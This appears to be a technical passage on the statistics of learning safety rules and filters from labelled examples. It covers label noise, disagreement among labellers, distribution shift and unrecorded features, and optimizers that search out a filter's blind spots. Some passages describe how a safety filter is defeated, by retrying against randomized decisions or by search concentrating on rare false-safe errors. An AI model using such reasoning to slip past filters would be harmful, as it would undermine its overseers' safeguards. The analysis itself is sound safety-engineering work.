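The formula also applies to a safety filter that must keep unsafe answers below a share α of those it releases, although these tasks are not safety filtering. If attackers get a model to produce unsafe answers 40% of the time, keeping them to 1% of released answers means blocking at least 39% of all answers. If only 1% of answers are unsafe, as may be the case in ordinary use, a filter that releases everything meets the same target with a false-safe rate of 100%.

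## When the rule is vague or the labels are wrong

The counts so far assume that every label is correct and that the true rules belong to the hypothesis class. Both assumptions can fail in a company's file of approved messages. A lawyer may know the rule against customer names and still miss a name in a long message. The lawyers may all agree that legal threats are unsafe, even though no candidate prohibition covers them. Two lawyers may also read the same joke about a competitor carefully and disagree about whether it is safe, because no rule settles the case.

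The company can identify the problem by asking several labellers to judge the same messages twice, some weeks apart. A labeller who made a slip will usually correct it the second time. If a prohibition is missing, the labellers agree with each other and repeat their labels, but no list in the class fits those labels. If no rule settles the case, each labeller repeats their own label, but the labellers disagree with each other. Relabelling corrects slips and a new prohibition fills a gap, but somebody has to decide how to treat unsettled cases.

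### Slips among safe examples

The closure never allows an unsafe case if every label is correct, however many examples it has. But if some unsafe cases are mislabelled as safe, more examples make it less safe. Suppose one in 1,000 messages marked safe is actually unsafe, and these messages all break the same true prohibition. A labeller would make about this many mistakes if 1% of messages were unsafe and the labeller missed one in ten of them.

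Valiant's learner deletes a prohibition as soon as one example labelled safe breaks it. If each example has a 0.1% chance of being a violation wrongly labelled safe, the learner deletes the true prohibition with probability 1 − 0.999^1,686, or about 81%, after 1,686 examples. The probability is 26% with 300 examples and practically 100% with 16,859. One wrong label can also distort the box, since a dangerously hot reading marked safe raises the temperature limit to that reading.

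The remedy that takes the least work is to have a second labeller check each message that would cause a deletion. The learner makes at most 20 deletions, so few messages need checking. If the second labeller catches nine in ten slips, independently of the first labeller, the chance of losing the true prohibition falls from 81% to about 16%.

If nobody can recheck the examples, the company can delete a prohibition only when enough examples break it. Requiring seven of the 1,686 examples to break it keeps the chance of deleting the true prohibition below 0.2%. However, at 95% confidence, this threshold removes only surplus prohibitions that each block more than about 1% of safe messages. Nineteen surplus prohibitions could each block slightly less than that and survive, so the list might forbid up to 19% of safe messages instead of 1%. About 47,000 examples, with a suitable threshold, would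 reduce this to about 4%.

Suppose only one of 20 prohibitions is true, and 0.1% of the examples break each of the 19 surplus ones. Slips add messages that break the true prohibition, also at a rate of 0.1%. The sample then contains 20 kinds of rare message in equal numbers, and nothing in it shows which kind is unsafe. However many examples the learner sees, it must either forbid all 20 kinds, including about 1.9% of safe messages, or allow some and risk allowing the unsafe one.

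Kearns and Li proved a general version of this limit in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, using groups of t cases much like those that define the one-centred star number. To keep both kinds of error below ε with a failure chance below 1/t, a learner with only safe examples needs a slip rate below ε/(t−1). At ε = 0.01, this is about one label in 1,900 for the prohibition list and one in 700 for the box. Kearns and Li also showed that a version of Valiant's learner comes within a constant factor of the best tolerable rate for such prohibition lists.

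For the box, the company can decide beforehand to discard the two most extreme readings at each of the eight limits, one limit after another. The peeling argument still works, but the limits now depend on 24 examples instead of eight, which raises the number of examples needed from 1,312 to about 3,250. When a fixed procedure leaves some examples outside the rules, Campi and Garatti also bound the error by counting those examples together with the ones that determine the result.

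Discarding a fixed number of examples stops working as the sample grows. At one slip in 1,000, a sample of 3,250 contains about three slips on average. If all the slips lie beyond the same limit, discarding two examples is not enough about 63% of the time. The company has to discard more examples as the sample grows, and it needs an upper estimate of the slip rate to decide how many.

### Random slips when both labels are available

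Random labelling errors do much less damage when the learner also sees unsafe examples. In *Learning From Noisy Examples*, Angluin and Laird (1988) assumed that each label is wrong with the same probability η, below one half, independently of the case and of the other labels. Even one wrong label can mean that no list fits the whole sample, so their learner picks the list that disagrees with the fewest labels.

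If a share η of the labels are wrong, the true list disagrees with that share. A list that is wrong on a share d of cases disagrees with a share η + d(1−2η) of the labels, because it disagrees with the correct labels where it is wrong and with the wrong labels where it is right. At η = 0.1, the true list disagrees with 10% of the labels, and a list with a 1% error disagrees with 10.8%. By the same formula, rules with a measured error of 14% on such labels are wrong on only 5% of cases.

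To tell the true list from every bad one, it is enough to estimate all the disagreement rates to within half of the gap ε(1−2η). Hoeffding's inequality then gives

m ≥ 2 ln(2|H|/δ) / (ε²(1−2η)²).

For the 20 prohibitions with ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and η = 0.1, the formula gives about 548,500 examples. The number is large mainly because of the factor 1/ε². When every label is correct (η = 0), the formula still gives 351,000, although 1,686 examples are enough in that case.

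Angluin and Laird report that Laird (1987) replaced 1/ε² with 1/ε. One can see why by comparing each bad list directly with the true one. Only cases on which the two lists differ affect the comparison, and the bad list can do at least as well only if half or more of the labels on those cases are wrong. For a list with error above ε, a Chernoff bound puts the probability of this at no more than e^(−εm(1−2√(η(1−η)))). Adding up over all the lists gives

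m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / (ε(1−2√(η(1−η)))).

| Chance that a label is wrong | Estimating every list's rate | Comparing each list with the true one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 351,000 | 1,686 |
| 0.1 | 548,500 | 4,215 |
| 0.2 | 975,100 | 8,430 |
| 0.4 | 8,776,000 | about 83,400 |

The second formula still grows in proportion to 1/(1−2η)² as η approaches 1/2. *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* extends the result to infinite classes with VC dimension d. It shows that on the order of d/(ε(1/2−η)²) examples are enough, up to logarithmic factors, and that this bound cannot be improved much.

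If labels are the main expense, it is usually better to label more messages once than to label each message several times. If five labellers each slip on 10% of messages, their majority label is wrong on 0.86%. The second formula then requires 2,067 messages instead of 4,215, but with five labels each, they need 10,335 labels. Repeated labels help more when there are only safe examples, because the slip rate then limits the tolerance achievable with any number of examples.

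Finding the list with the fewest disagreements can take too long when there are many candidates. Angluin and Laird proved that the problem is NP-complete even for simple lists of requirements, so no known method solves it quickly in every case. Their alternative is to check each prohibition separately, by measuring what share of the messages that break it are labelled safe. At η = 0.1, this share is about 10% for a true prohibition. If half of the messages that break a surplus prohibition are safe, the share is about 50%. The company can make this comparison only if it keeps its rejected messages as well as its approved ones.

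### Slips that depend on the case

Labellers usually make more mistakes on difficult cases. Under Massart noise, also called bounded noise, the chance of a wrong label may vary from case to case but never exceeds some η below one half. The direct comparison still works with this upper limit, so 4,215 examples are still enough at η = 0.1. Hanneke proved that, under this condition, the best achievable excess error falls in proportion to 1/m exactly when the general version of the class's star number is finite, and in proportion to ln(m)/m otherwise.

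Under Tsybakov noise, the chance of a wrong label can be arbitrarily close to one half, as long as such cases are rare. The number of examples needed then grows as 1/ε raised to a power between one and two, depending on how rare these cases are.

If some cases are more likely to be labelled wrongly than correctly, choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels can produce the wrong rule. In Angluin and Laird's example, the true set contains two kinds of case. One makes up 10% of cases and has wrong labels 60% of the time, while the other makes up 90% and has wrong labels 48% of the time. The true rule disagrees with 49.2% of the labels, but a rule that excludes the rarer kind disagrees with only 47.2%, so more data makes the learner more likely to pick the wrong rule.

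Jabbari, Holte and Zilles (2012), in *PAC-Learning with General Class Noise Models*, studied labels that become less reliable near the boundary between safe and unsafe cases. In one of their models, the chance that a labeller marks a case as safe equals the share of safe cases among those nearby. A single limit on one quantity can still be learned under this model, but some classes of rules with finite VC dimension cannot. If the noise makes two different rules produce the same pattern of labels, no number of examples can tell them apart, and the error can be as large as half the share of cases on which the rules differ.

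### Errors without any pattern

Some errors follow no stable probability. A faulty sensor may corrupt a burst of readings, or somebody may plant false examples. Kearns and Li model such errors by letting an adversary who knows the true rules and the learner's method replace each example with probability η. They proved that, even with both safe and unsafe examples, learning to tolerance ε requires η to be below ε/(1+ε) for practically every class of rules of interest.

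The proof uses two rules that differ on a small share ε of each kind of case. At the limiting rate, the adversary can supply enough false examples to make the samples look identical whichever rule is true. When ε is 0.01, the limit is 0.99%, and a larger sample does not help above that rate.

If fewer than ε/4 of the examples are corrupted, which is well below the limit, any list that disagrees with at most ε/2 of each sample meets the tolerance with high probability. For the 20 prohibitions at ε = 0.01, Kearns and Li's proof shows that about 42,000 examples of each kind are enough. The number rises steeply close to the limit. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* shows that learners need at least on the order of ε/Δ² + d/Δ examples, where Δ is how far the corruption rate is below the limit. With d = 20, and ignoring constant factors, this is about 35,000 examples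 at a corruption rate of 0.90% and 1.2 million at 0.98%.

These limits apply to rules that always give the same answer on the same case. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, proved that rules that answer at random on some cases can halve the smallest achievable error, which is otherwise η/(1−η). If the adversary can corrupt only labels, the error falls from 2η to η. Randomizing helps only where a single case is common enough to account for much of the error. Otherwise, a fixed rule can do about as well.

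Random decisions are risky for a safety filter. If the filter allows a doubtful message half the time, a sender who tries it five times has a 97% chance of getting it through at least once. Sending the message to a person for review avoids that problem.

### A true rule outside the class

Even with perfect labels, a learner cannot find the true rule if its hypothesis class doesn't contain it. Learning the best rule in a class that may contain no perfect one is called agnostic learning. The learner then has to estimate how often each candidate rule is wrong, and the accuracy of that estimate improves only with the square root of the sample size.

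Lecture notes from UMass use Hoeffding's inequality for this step. For any given list, the probability that the measured error differs from the true error by more than ε/2 is at most 2e^(−mε²/2). Requiring these probabilities to add up to at most δ over all the lists gives Bloch's formula, which includes the factor 1/ε² and gives 351,000 examples for the 20 prohibitions. If every measured error is within ε/2 of the true error, the list with the lowest measured error is at most ε worse than the best list.

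The 1/ε² growth is a worst case. If the best list errs on a share L of cases, sharper bounds on the number of examples grow in proportion to (L + ε)/ε², which is on the order of 1/ε when L is no larger than ε.

The guarantee is relative to the best list, which may itself be unsafe. Suppose 1% of messages are unsafe, and half of those are legal threats that break none of the 20 prohibitions. The best list then allows half of all unsafe messages, which gives it an error rate of 0.5% across all messages. At ε = 0.01, the guarantee permits an error rate of up to 1.5%. An empty list, which allows every message, would satisfy the guarantee because its error rate is 1%.

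A learner that sees only safe examples cannot count on a relative guarantee either. Ben-David and colleagues cite work on detecting unfamiliar cases that implies no method succeeds in general in the agnostic setting. Adding "no legal threats" to the list improves safety more here than any number of further examples would.

### Measuring disagreement

A cautious labeller and a lenient one can disagree no matter how careful they both are. Chen and colleagues and Lamb and colleagues both used BeaverTails, a dataset whose safety labels came from crowdworkers. Its creators reported in 2023 that the crowdworkers agreed about 82% of the time.

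An agreement rate alone does not show why people disagree. Two labellers would agree 82% of the time if each independently had a 10% chance of mislabelling each example. The same rate would result if 64% of the examples were clear to everyone and opinion was evenly split on the other 36%. Collecting more labels per example would reveal the right answers in the first case, but would not settle the split examples in the second because they have no majority answer.

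Five labels per answer can distinguish independent slips from divided opinion. Independent slips would produce a three-to-two split on about 8% of answers, while opinion divided evenly on 36% of answers would produce one on more than 22% of all answers. Recording who gave each label also helps, because people who object to the same kind of answer each time are probably applying a different standard.

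### Choosing what the labels should mean

Before the company can work out how many examples it needs, it has to choose which label to treat as correct, usually the majority label. On a message that 60% of labellers consider safe, the majority of a random panel of five matches the majority of all labellers only 68% of the time. A 95% match rate requires a panel of about 65. With enough examples, the learned rules are guaranteed to rarely depart from the majority's judgement, but they may still allow a message that 49% of labellers call unsafe.

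The company could instead set a limit on the share of labellers who object, allowing a message only if fewer than 10% of all labellers would call it unsafe. If 29 randomly chosen labellers all accept a message, the company can be 95% confident that it meets this limit. A model that predicts the share for new messages needs fewer labels per message because it can learn from similar ones, but its guarantee then covers only average accuracy, not each message.

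A three-zone rule allows some cases, forbids others and refers those in between to a person. Suppose five labellers each apply their own subset of the 20 prohibitions without mistakes. The company runs Valiant's learner separately on each labeller's safe examples to produce five lists of prohibitions. It allows a message if all five lists allow it, forbids it if all five forbid it, and refers it to a person otherwise.

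Dividing the 5% failure chance among the five lists raises the number of safe examples needed per labeller from 1,686 to 1,847, for a total of 9,235. With 95% confidence, each list forbids at most 1% of the messages that its labeller considers safe, so the messages that all five consider safe but the rule does not allow make up at most 5% of all messages. The rule never allows a message that any of the five would forbid.

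| Target | What the count can guarantee | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | Few departures from the majority's judgement | How strongly the minority objects |
| Share who object | A small average error in the predicted share | Which share is acceptable |
| Three zones | No automatic approval against the rules of any of the five labellers | How many cases a person must judge |

None of these counts limits the size of the middle zone. If 5% of 10,000 daily messages fall in it, somebody has to judge 500 messages a day. The company can estimate this share from a random sample before it adopts the rule. Apart from disagreement about familiar cases, a system may also refer a case because it looks unfamiliar. The guarantee covers only these five people, and a sixth might apply a prohibition that none of the five applies.

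### Noise or differing standards

Some people treat disagreement among labellers as noise because the company has one policy and labellers interpret it imperfectly. On this view, averaging their answers should recover what the policy requires. This describes tired or badly trained labellers well, and clearer instructions should make them agree more often.

Averaging labels also removes minority judgements that are consistent and well informed. Suppose only 20% of labellers recognise a coded insult because it targets a group they belong to. A majority of a random panel of five will call the message unsafe about 6% of the time, and a majority of a panel of 25 almost never will, so adding labellers makes the message more likely to be wrongly labelled safe.

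Others treat disagreement as evidence that labellers have different standards, and would keep every label and record who gave it. But labellers also make mistakes, and a filter still has to allow the message, block it or refer it. If each labeller independently has a 10% chance of making a mistake, a safe message shown to 29 people will get at least one objection about 95% of the time, so a rule that blocked a message after a single objection would block nearly everything.

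Asking people to judge the same cases again can settle part of this dispute. Objections that disappear on a second look are slips, and averaging easily removes them. If the same people repeat an objection, someone with authority has to decide whose standard applies, because that can't be determined from the examples. The company can often write the decision into the rules, for example by stating that initials count as a customer name. The cases it covers then have a settled answer, so the ordinary counts of examples needed apply to them again.

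## When the cases met in use differ from the examples

The counts so far are based on the assumption that the cases met in use come from the same source as the examples. Three changes can break this assumption. The mix of cases may change, such as when a machine moves to a hotter country. The rule may change, such as when a regulator lowers a pressure limit. Or a feature that nobody recorded may begin to matter, such as when a plant switches to a different coolant.

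Statisticians call a change in the mix of cases "covariate shift". *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) defines it as a change in how often each combination of recorded features occurs, while the distribution of labels for each combination stays the same. A new rule or an unrecorded feature changes the labels, which is more dangerous for rules learned from safe examples.

### A new mix of cases

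In the realizable case, the closure still makes no false-safe errors under any new mix of cases, because Ben-David and colleagues' argument for this doesn't depend on how often each case occurs. For example, a machine moved to a hotter country may stop more often than necessary, but the tightest box around its old safe readings still allows nothing unsafe.

The false-unsafe error can grow, because the safe cases that the closure forbids may become more common. If the closure forbade at most a share ε of safe cases in the old mix, and no group of safe cases becomes more than C times as frequent among the safe cases, the closure forbids at most Cε in the new mix. To keep the limit at ε, the learner has to reduce the error on the old mix to at most ε/C, which takes about C times as many examples.

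With C = 10, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the box needs 13,146 examples instead of 1,312, and the prohibition list needs 16,859 instead of 1,686. If the company keeps its original sample, the guaranteed error bound rises from 1% of safe cases to 10%. Collecting 1,312 safe examples from the new setting is usually cheaper, and that is enough for the box without any assumption about C. The company can keep the old examples too, since their labels are still correct and they can only enlarge the closure.

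The factor C is useless for kinds of case that the old source never produced, because any finite multiple of zero is still zero. If all the recorded readings come from summer and every winter reading is colder than all of them, the box forbids every safe winter reading, and adding more summer readings would not help.

For rules that are not closures, a new mix of cases can also raise the false-safe error, even if the rules passed a held-out test, because the test measured error only on the old mix. Suppose a filter misses every fake invoice but catches all other attacks, and fake invoices are 0.5% of attacks. The filter has a 22% chance of catching all 299 attacks in a random test. If fake invoices later make up half of all attacks, it will miss half of all attacks.

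### A bound that adds a distance

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues gave a bound for changed sources in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains* (2010). For any rule set h in the class,

new error of h ≤ old error of h + D + λ,

where all errors are shares of all cases. D measures how far apart the two sources are, as seen by the class. For any two rule sets, one can compare the share of cases on which they disagree in the old setting with the share in the new one, and D is the largest difference for any pair. The last term, λ, is the smallest total of old and new error that any single rule set in the class achieves.

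To prove the bound, let h* be the rule set that achieves λ. The new error of h is at most the new error of h* plus the share of new cases on which h and h* disagree. That share is at most D larger than the share of old cases on which they disagree. The old share is at most the old error of h plus the old error of h*. Adding these up gives the bound.

Two unlabelled samples are enough to estimate D, because checking whether two rule sets disagree on a case needs no labels. But finding the pair of rule sets with the largest difference may take too long. *Learning Intersections of Halfspaces with Distribution Shift* (2024) points out that this approach gives a learner with limited computing time no guarantee without strong assumptions about the new source.

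Estimating λ requires labels from the new setting. Suppose a machine's temperature is spread evenly between 60 and 100 degrees both before and after a change, but the highest safe temperature falls from 90 to 80. The unlabelled readings look the same, so D is zero. For any limit between 80 and 90, the error rates in the two settings add up to 25%, so λ is 25%. A rule with the limit at 90, which made no errors before the change, is now wrong on 25% of cases. If the highest safe temperature had stayed at 90, the unlabelled readings would have been the same, but λ would have been zero.

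If the rule has not changed and belongs to the class, λ is zero and the bound that uses D can be compared directly with the bound that uses C. Suppose the old error is 1% and the temperatures move from an even spread over 60 to 100 degrees to an even spread over 80 to 100. No group of cases becomes more than twice as common, so C is 2 and the new error is at most 2%. D is 50%, so the bound that uses D is 51%. The bound that uses D is tighter if 3% of the new cases are of a kind never seen before and the rest follow the old mix. C is then infinite, but D is at most 3%, so the new error is at most 4%.

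### Reweighting the old examples

If the company knows how much more or less common each kind of case has become, it can weight the old examples to match. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani et al., 2019) does this for conformal prediction, the family of methods behind the average guarantees for filter thresholds.

Suppose a company calibrated its filter on 1,000 attacks, 90% phishing emails and 10% fake invoices, and now expects equal numbers of each. Each phishing email gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each fake invoice a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5. The company then sets the threshold so that the weighted share of missed attacks meets its target. The method assumes that the weights are correct and that the attacks within each kind have not changed.

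Weighting reduces the effective sample size, because a few heavily weighted examples now decide the result. Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, measures this loss by the average of the squared weights in the old mix. For the attacks, this is 0.9 × 0.56² + 0.1 × 5², or about 2.8, so the 1,000 attacks are equivalent to about 360 unweighted ones. Pournaderi proves that no method of setting a threshold can avoid a loss of this order for every source. With weighted thresholds, the loss can be greater. If the attacks with the lowest risk scores are nearly all fake invoices, the sample is equivalent to only about 200 unweighted attacks.

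The ordinary weighted method guarantees the miss rate only on average over calibration sets. Pournaderi also gives a version whose guarantee holds with high probability, by aiming for a miss rate somewhat below the target. With a target of 5%, a 5% chance that the guarantee fails, and weights of up to 4, this version needs about 1,100 examples to give any usable threshold.

One very large weight need not greatly increase the number of examples needed. In Pournaderi's main example, a small group makes up 0.05% of the old cases and about 1% of the new ones, so its weight is 21. If a company uses this largest weight as the factor C and wants to miss at most 5% of new attacks, it has to show that it misses at most 0.24% of old ones, which takes 1,257 attacks without a miss. Alternatively, it can assume that the filter misses the whole group. The new miss rate is then at most 1% plus 99% of the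 old one, so an old miss rate of 4.04% is low enough, and showing that takes only 73 attacks without a miss. Pournaderi generalises this approach by capping the weights and adding the resulting error to the bound. The drawback for safety work is that the guarantee then allows the filter to miss every attack in the small group.

Errors in the weights also weaken the guarantee. If the company plans for equal numbers of phishing emails and fake invoices, but the true split is 40% phishing emails and 60% fake invoices, the miss rate may be up to ten percentage points above the target. Pournaderi notes that the calibration data look the same whichever split is true, so the company cannot detect the mistake from them. Errors in the weights do harm only if they are related to the risk score. For example, a wrong split makes no difference if the filter misses both kinds of attack equally often.

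### Bounds for every nearby source

When nobody knows how the mix will change, one can ask for a guarantee that covers every source within some distance of the old one. The Wasserstein distance between two sources is the smallest average distance the old cases must be moved to produce the new ones. If every temperature rises by half a degree and nothing else changes, the distance is half a degree.

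Campi, Carè and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions*, turned an upper limit μ on this distance into a guarantee. If cases move by μ on average, at most a share μ/R of them can move farther than R, by Markov's inequality. The rest end up outside the learned set only if they started outside it or within R of its edge. The old examples show how common such starting points are. With high probability, then, the share of new cases outside the learned set is at most

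ε(s) + μ/R.

Here s is roughly the number of examples that lie outside the learned set, on its edge, or within R of its edge. ε(s) is the scenario bound for a sample in which s examples matter. A larger R makes the second term smaller but raises s. The user can try several values of R and keep the best result, after dividing the failure chance among them.

Campi and colleagues tested the bound on the convex hull of random points in a disk of radius one. They then moved the source of the points by the permitted average distance in two ways. One pushed points near the rim out to the rim, and the other pushed points near the edge of the hull just outside it.

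| Points | Average distance moved, μ | Bound on new points outside the hull | Outside after moves to the rim | Outside after moves across the hull's edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.001 | 20.9% | 7.2% | 11.8% |
| 2,000 | 0.0001 | 6.6% | 2.6% | 3.7% |

The bound is less than twice the largest share found, even though it must hold for every original source and every permitted change. It also holds if someone chooses the new source after seeing the learned set, as in the last column. The main difficulty is that the user must supply μ, and the old examples contain no information about it.

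Pantazis and Chong (2026) applied the result to whole trajectories in *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees*. From 1,000 simulated runs of 25 steps each, they estimated the region the system would occupy at each step. They then tested the regions on 3,000 runs from a slightly different source. The share of runs that left the regions stayed below the bound for all three region shapes they tried. They warn that μ/R can become large when the sources differ significantly.

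Pantazis and Chong fit the regions to shifted copies of each run as well as to the run itself. This makes sense for predicting where a system will go, but it is risky for learning a safe set, because the shifted copies have no labels and a set that includes them may allow unsafe cases. Campi and colleagues' theorem also applies to a set fitted only to the original examples, so a learner that uses the closure can use the theorem's bound and still make no false-safe errors. The bound then limits how often the closure forbids safe cases.

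### Abstaining on unfamiliar cases

A learned rule can also abstain on cases that look unfamiliar. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) give the example of a system trained on lung scans from before 2019, which may miss the abnormalities that COVID-19 causes. They show that abstaining gives a guarantee for cases from any new source, provided that the learner has unlabelled cases from that source and that the true rule has not changed and belongs to a class of finite VC dimension.

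The Rejectron algorithm first learns a rule set from the labelled old examples. It then searches the class for another rule set that agrees with the first on nearly all the old examples but disagrees with it on many new cases. The old examples cannot show which rule set is right on those cases, so the algorithm abstains wherever the two rule sets disagree. It repeats the search until no such rule set is left.

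The guarantee limits the share of new cases that the rules judge wrongly plus the share of old cases on which they abstain. With n examples of each kind, this sum falls in proportion to √(d/n), compared with d/n when the source stays the same. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the slower rate is unavoidable. For the box, where d is eight, a limit of 1% requires on the order of 80,000 examples instead of 800, ignoring constants and logarithms.

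There is no absolute limit on how often the rules may abstain on the new cases. If 30% of the new cases are of a kind that never occurred before, the rules may refer all of them to a person. The referrals may also fall mostly on one group of people. Goldwasser and colleagues advise against using their method in such situations and recommend collecting a more diverse sample, even at greater expense.

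With safe examples alone, the closure already works this way if the company asks a person about cases outside it instead of forbidding them. The closure then needs neither unlabelled cases nor the larger sample to avoid false-safe errors.

### Testing for a harmful shift

A company can test whether a change of setting matters before it relies on its old rules there. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan formalised such tests in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023). The learner receives labelled examples from the old source and unlabelled cases from the new one, then either rejects, or accepts and outputs a rule set. If it accepts, the rule set's error in the new setting must be within the tolerance with high probability. The learner must also usually accept when the two sources are the same, since otherwise it could meet the first requirement by always rejecting.

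This approach assumes nothing about the new source except that the same rule applies in both settings. The main obstacle is computing time. *Learning Intersections of Halfspaces with Distribution Shift* improves the algorithms for safe sets with several straight boundaries and proves lower bounds for such tests.

A closure is simple to test in the new setting because its only errors there are safe cases that it forbids. Its error rate therefore cannot exceed the share of cases it forbids. If 299 random new cases all fall inside the closure, the company can be 95% confident, without labelling any of them, that the closure is wrong on at most 1% of new cases. If some fall outside, a labeller has to judge whether they are unsafe or merely new.

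A test that uses labels from the new setting can detect more. On the 16 transfers between datasets where calibrated thresholds mostly failed, Kotte also tried a running test that uses the true outcome of each answer. It correctly withheld its certificate in all 16, and on streams where the target was achievable, it let the system answer 65% to 97% of questions.

### When the rule changes

If the rule becomes stricter, some of the old safe examples are no longer safe. Suppose a pressure limit falls from 90 bar to 80 and the file contains a safe reading of 88. The tightest box around the examples still allows 88 bar, and adding new safe examples can never shrink it. The company can fix this only by dropping the old examples or having somebody check them against the new rule. After a sudden change on a known date, the company starts again and needs 1,312 examples from after that date to learn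 the box. If the rule only becomes looser, all the old examples are still safe and the company can keep them.

Gradual change is harder to handle. *Finite sample learning of moving targets* (Vertovec, Margellos and Prandini, 2024) studies a rule that may change after every example. The learner sees safe and unsafe cases, each labelled by the rule in force at the time, and must predict the labels the next rule would give. It picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels it has seen. Suppose the past rules disagree with the next one, on average, on at most a share M of cases, where M is known and below one quarter. Then, with enough examples, the learner's error is at most 4M + ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

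The factor of four comes from two doublings. With enough examples, the next rule disagrees with at most a share 2M of the old labels. The learner's choice disagrees with no more labels than the next rule does, so the two can differ from each other on at most 4M of the sample. The sufficient number of examples for this to carry over to new cases is

m ≥ (5(4M + ε)/ε²) × (ln(8/δ) + d ln(40(4M + ε)/ε²)).

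For the box with M = 0.25%, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is about 77,000 examples, and the guaranteed error is 2% of all cases. Vertovec and colleagues also require m ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2L²), where L is a lower limit on μ. Even if L equals M, this gives about 295,000 examples. The number rises as the rule moves less, which makes little sense and results from using Hoeffding's inequality for a rare event. A Chernoff bound gives m ≥ 3 ln(2/δ)/M instead, or about 4,400 examples, and requires no lower limit on the movement.

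Old examples can weaken this guarantee. Suppose 1% of cases change their label each year and never change back. If the examples are spread over the last six months, their labels differ from today's rule in 0.25% of cases on average, which is the value of M used above. If they are spread over the last five years, the figure is 2.5%, and the guaranteed error is above 10% no matter how many examples the company has. To get the 2% guarantee, the company has to label about 77,000 cases within six months. If it can't, it has to either accept too few examples or add older ones with outdated labels.

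### A feature nobody recorded

The closure can also make false-safe errors even when every label is right and the safety rules have not changed. Suppose a machine is safe up to 90 degrees with its usual coolant but only up to 70 with a cheaper one. The log records temperature, pressure, speed and load, but not the coolant. All 1,312 safe readings come from runs with the usual coolant. The highest temperature among them is 89 degrees, so the tightest box allows temperatures up to 89, which is unsafe with the cheaper coolant.

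The plant then switches to the cheaper coolant and otherwise runs the machine as before. The box had made no false-safe errors until the switch. If 15% of readings lie between 70 and 89 degrees and another 1% lie above 89, 16% of readings are now unsafe, and the box allows 15 out of every 16 of them.

None of the methods based on unlabelled cases can detect this, because the four recorded quantities have the same distribution as before. Every weight is one, D and the Wasserstein distance are zero, and no case looks unfamiliar. But if a labeller checks 20 random readings from the new setting, there is a 96% chance that at least one is an unsafe reading that the box allows.

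Recording a feature that never varies can prevent the error. If the log had included the coolant, the closure would have allowed only the usual coolant, and the machine would have stopped after the switch. This no longer works once the log contains a safe reading with the cheaper coolant, say at 60 degrees, because a single box around all the readings then allows 89 degrees with either coolant. The true temperature limit depends on the coolant, which a single box can't represent, so the engineer needs a separate box for each coolant and 1,312 examples for each box.

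Even if the plant had used both coolants from the start, the safe examples would not have revealed a problem. Unsafe examples would have helped, because the log would then have contained nearly identical readings with opposite labels. Such pairs suggest that a label is wrong or a feature is missing.

### When an optimizer chooses the cases

Many systems generate proposals, discard those the rules forbid and use the highest-scoring one left, rather than taking cases as they come. Suppose 0.1% of proposals are false-safe, meaning unsafe but allowed by the rules. The probability that a search over 1,000 independent proposals includes at least one of these is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or 63%.

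A proposal that breaks a true rule but no learned one may well score highest in the search, because safety rules often forbid things that would otherwise be profitable, such as running a machine beyond its safe speed. If such a proposal always scores highest, 63% of searches end in an unsafe choice, even though the learned rules are wrong on only one proposal in 1,000.

Choosing the best of N proposals is a change of mix with C at most N, because the chosen proposal can belong to a given group only if at least one of the N does, and the probability of that is at most N times the group's share. With ten proposals, the 0.1% becomes at most 1%, but with 1,000 the bound is 100% and so gives no guarantee.

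To keep the chance of a false-safe proposal among 1,000 below 5%, no more than about 0.005% of proposals can be false-safe. Showing this with 95% confidence requires testing about 58,400 random proposals and finding no false-safe errors. Even that is not enough if the search uses the results of earlier proposals to improve later ones, because it can then concentrate on an error that random proposals would almost never contain. Goldwasser and colleagues make the same point about adversaries, who can find a single mistake and repeat it.

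With a strong optimizer, the guarantee must therefore cover every case the optimizer can reach, not just a share of them. The closure gives such a guarantee when the problem is realizable. But optimization also makes a wrong hypothesis class more harmful. If legal threats get more customers to pay and no candidate prohibition covers them, a search for the most effective message is likely to end at a legal threat, however rare such messages were in the company's files.

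Without such a guarantee, the company can test the search's final choices instead of its proposals. If it runs the search on 299 random tasks and a labeller finds every chosen proposal safe, it can be 95% confident that at most 1% of searches end in an unsafe choice. This result applies only to that search on tasks from the same source. If the company raises the number of proposals from 1,000 to 10,000, it has to run the test again.
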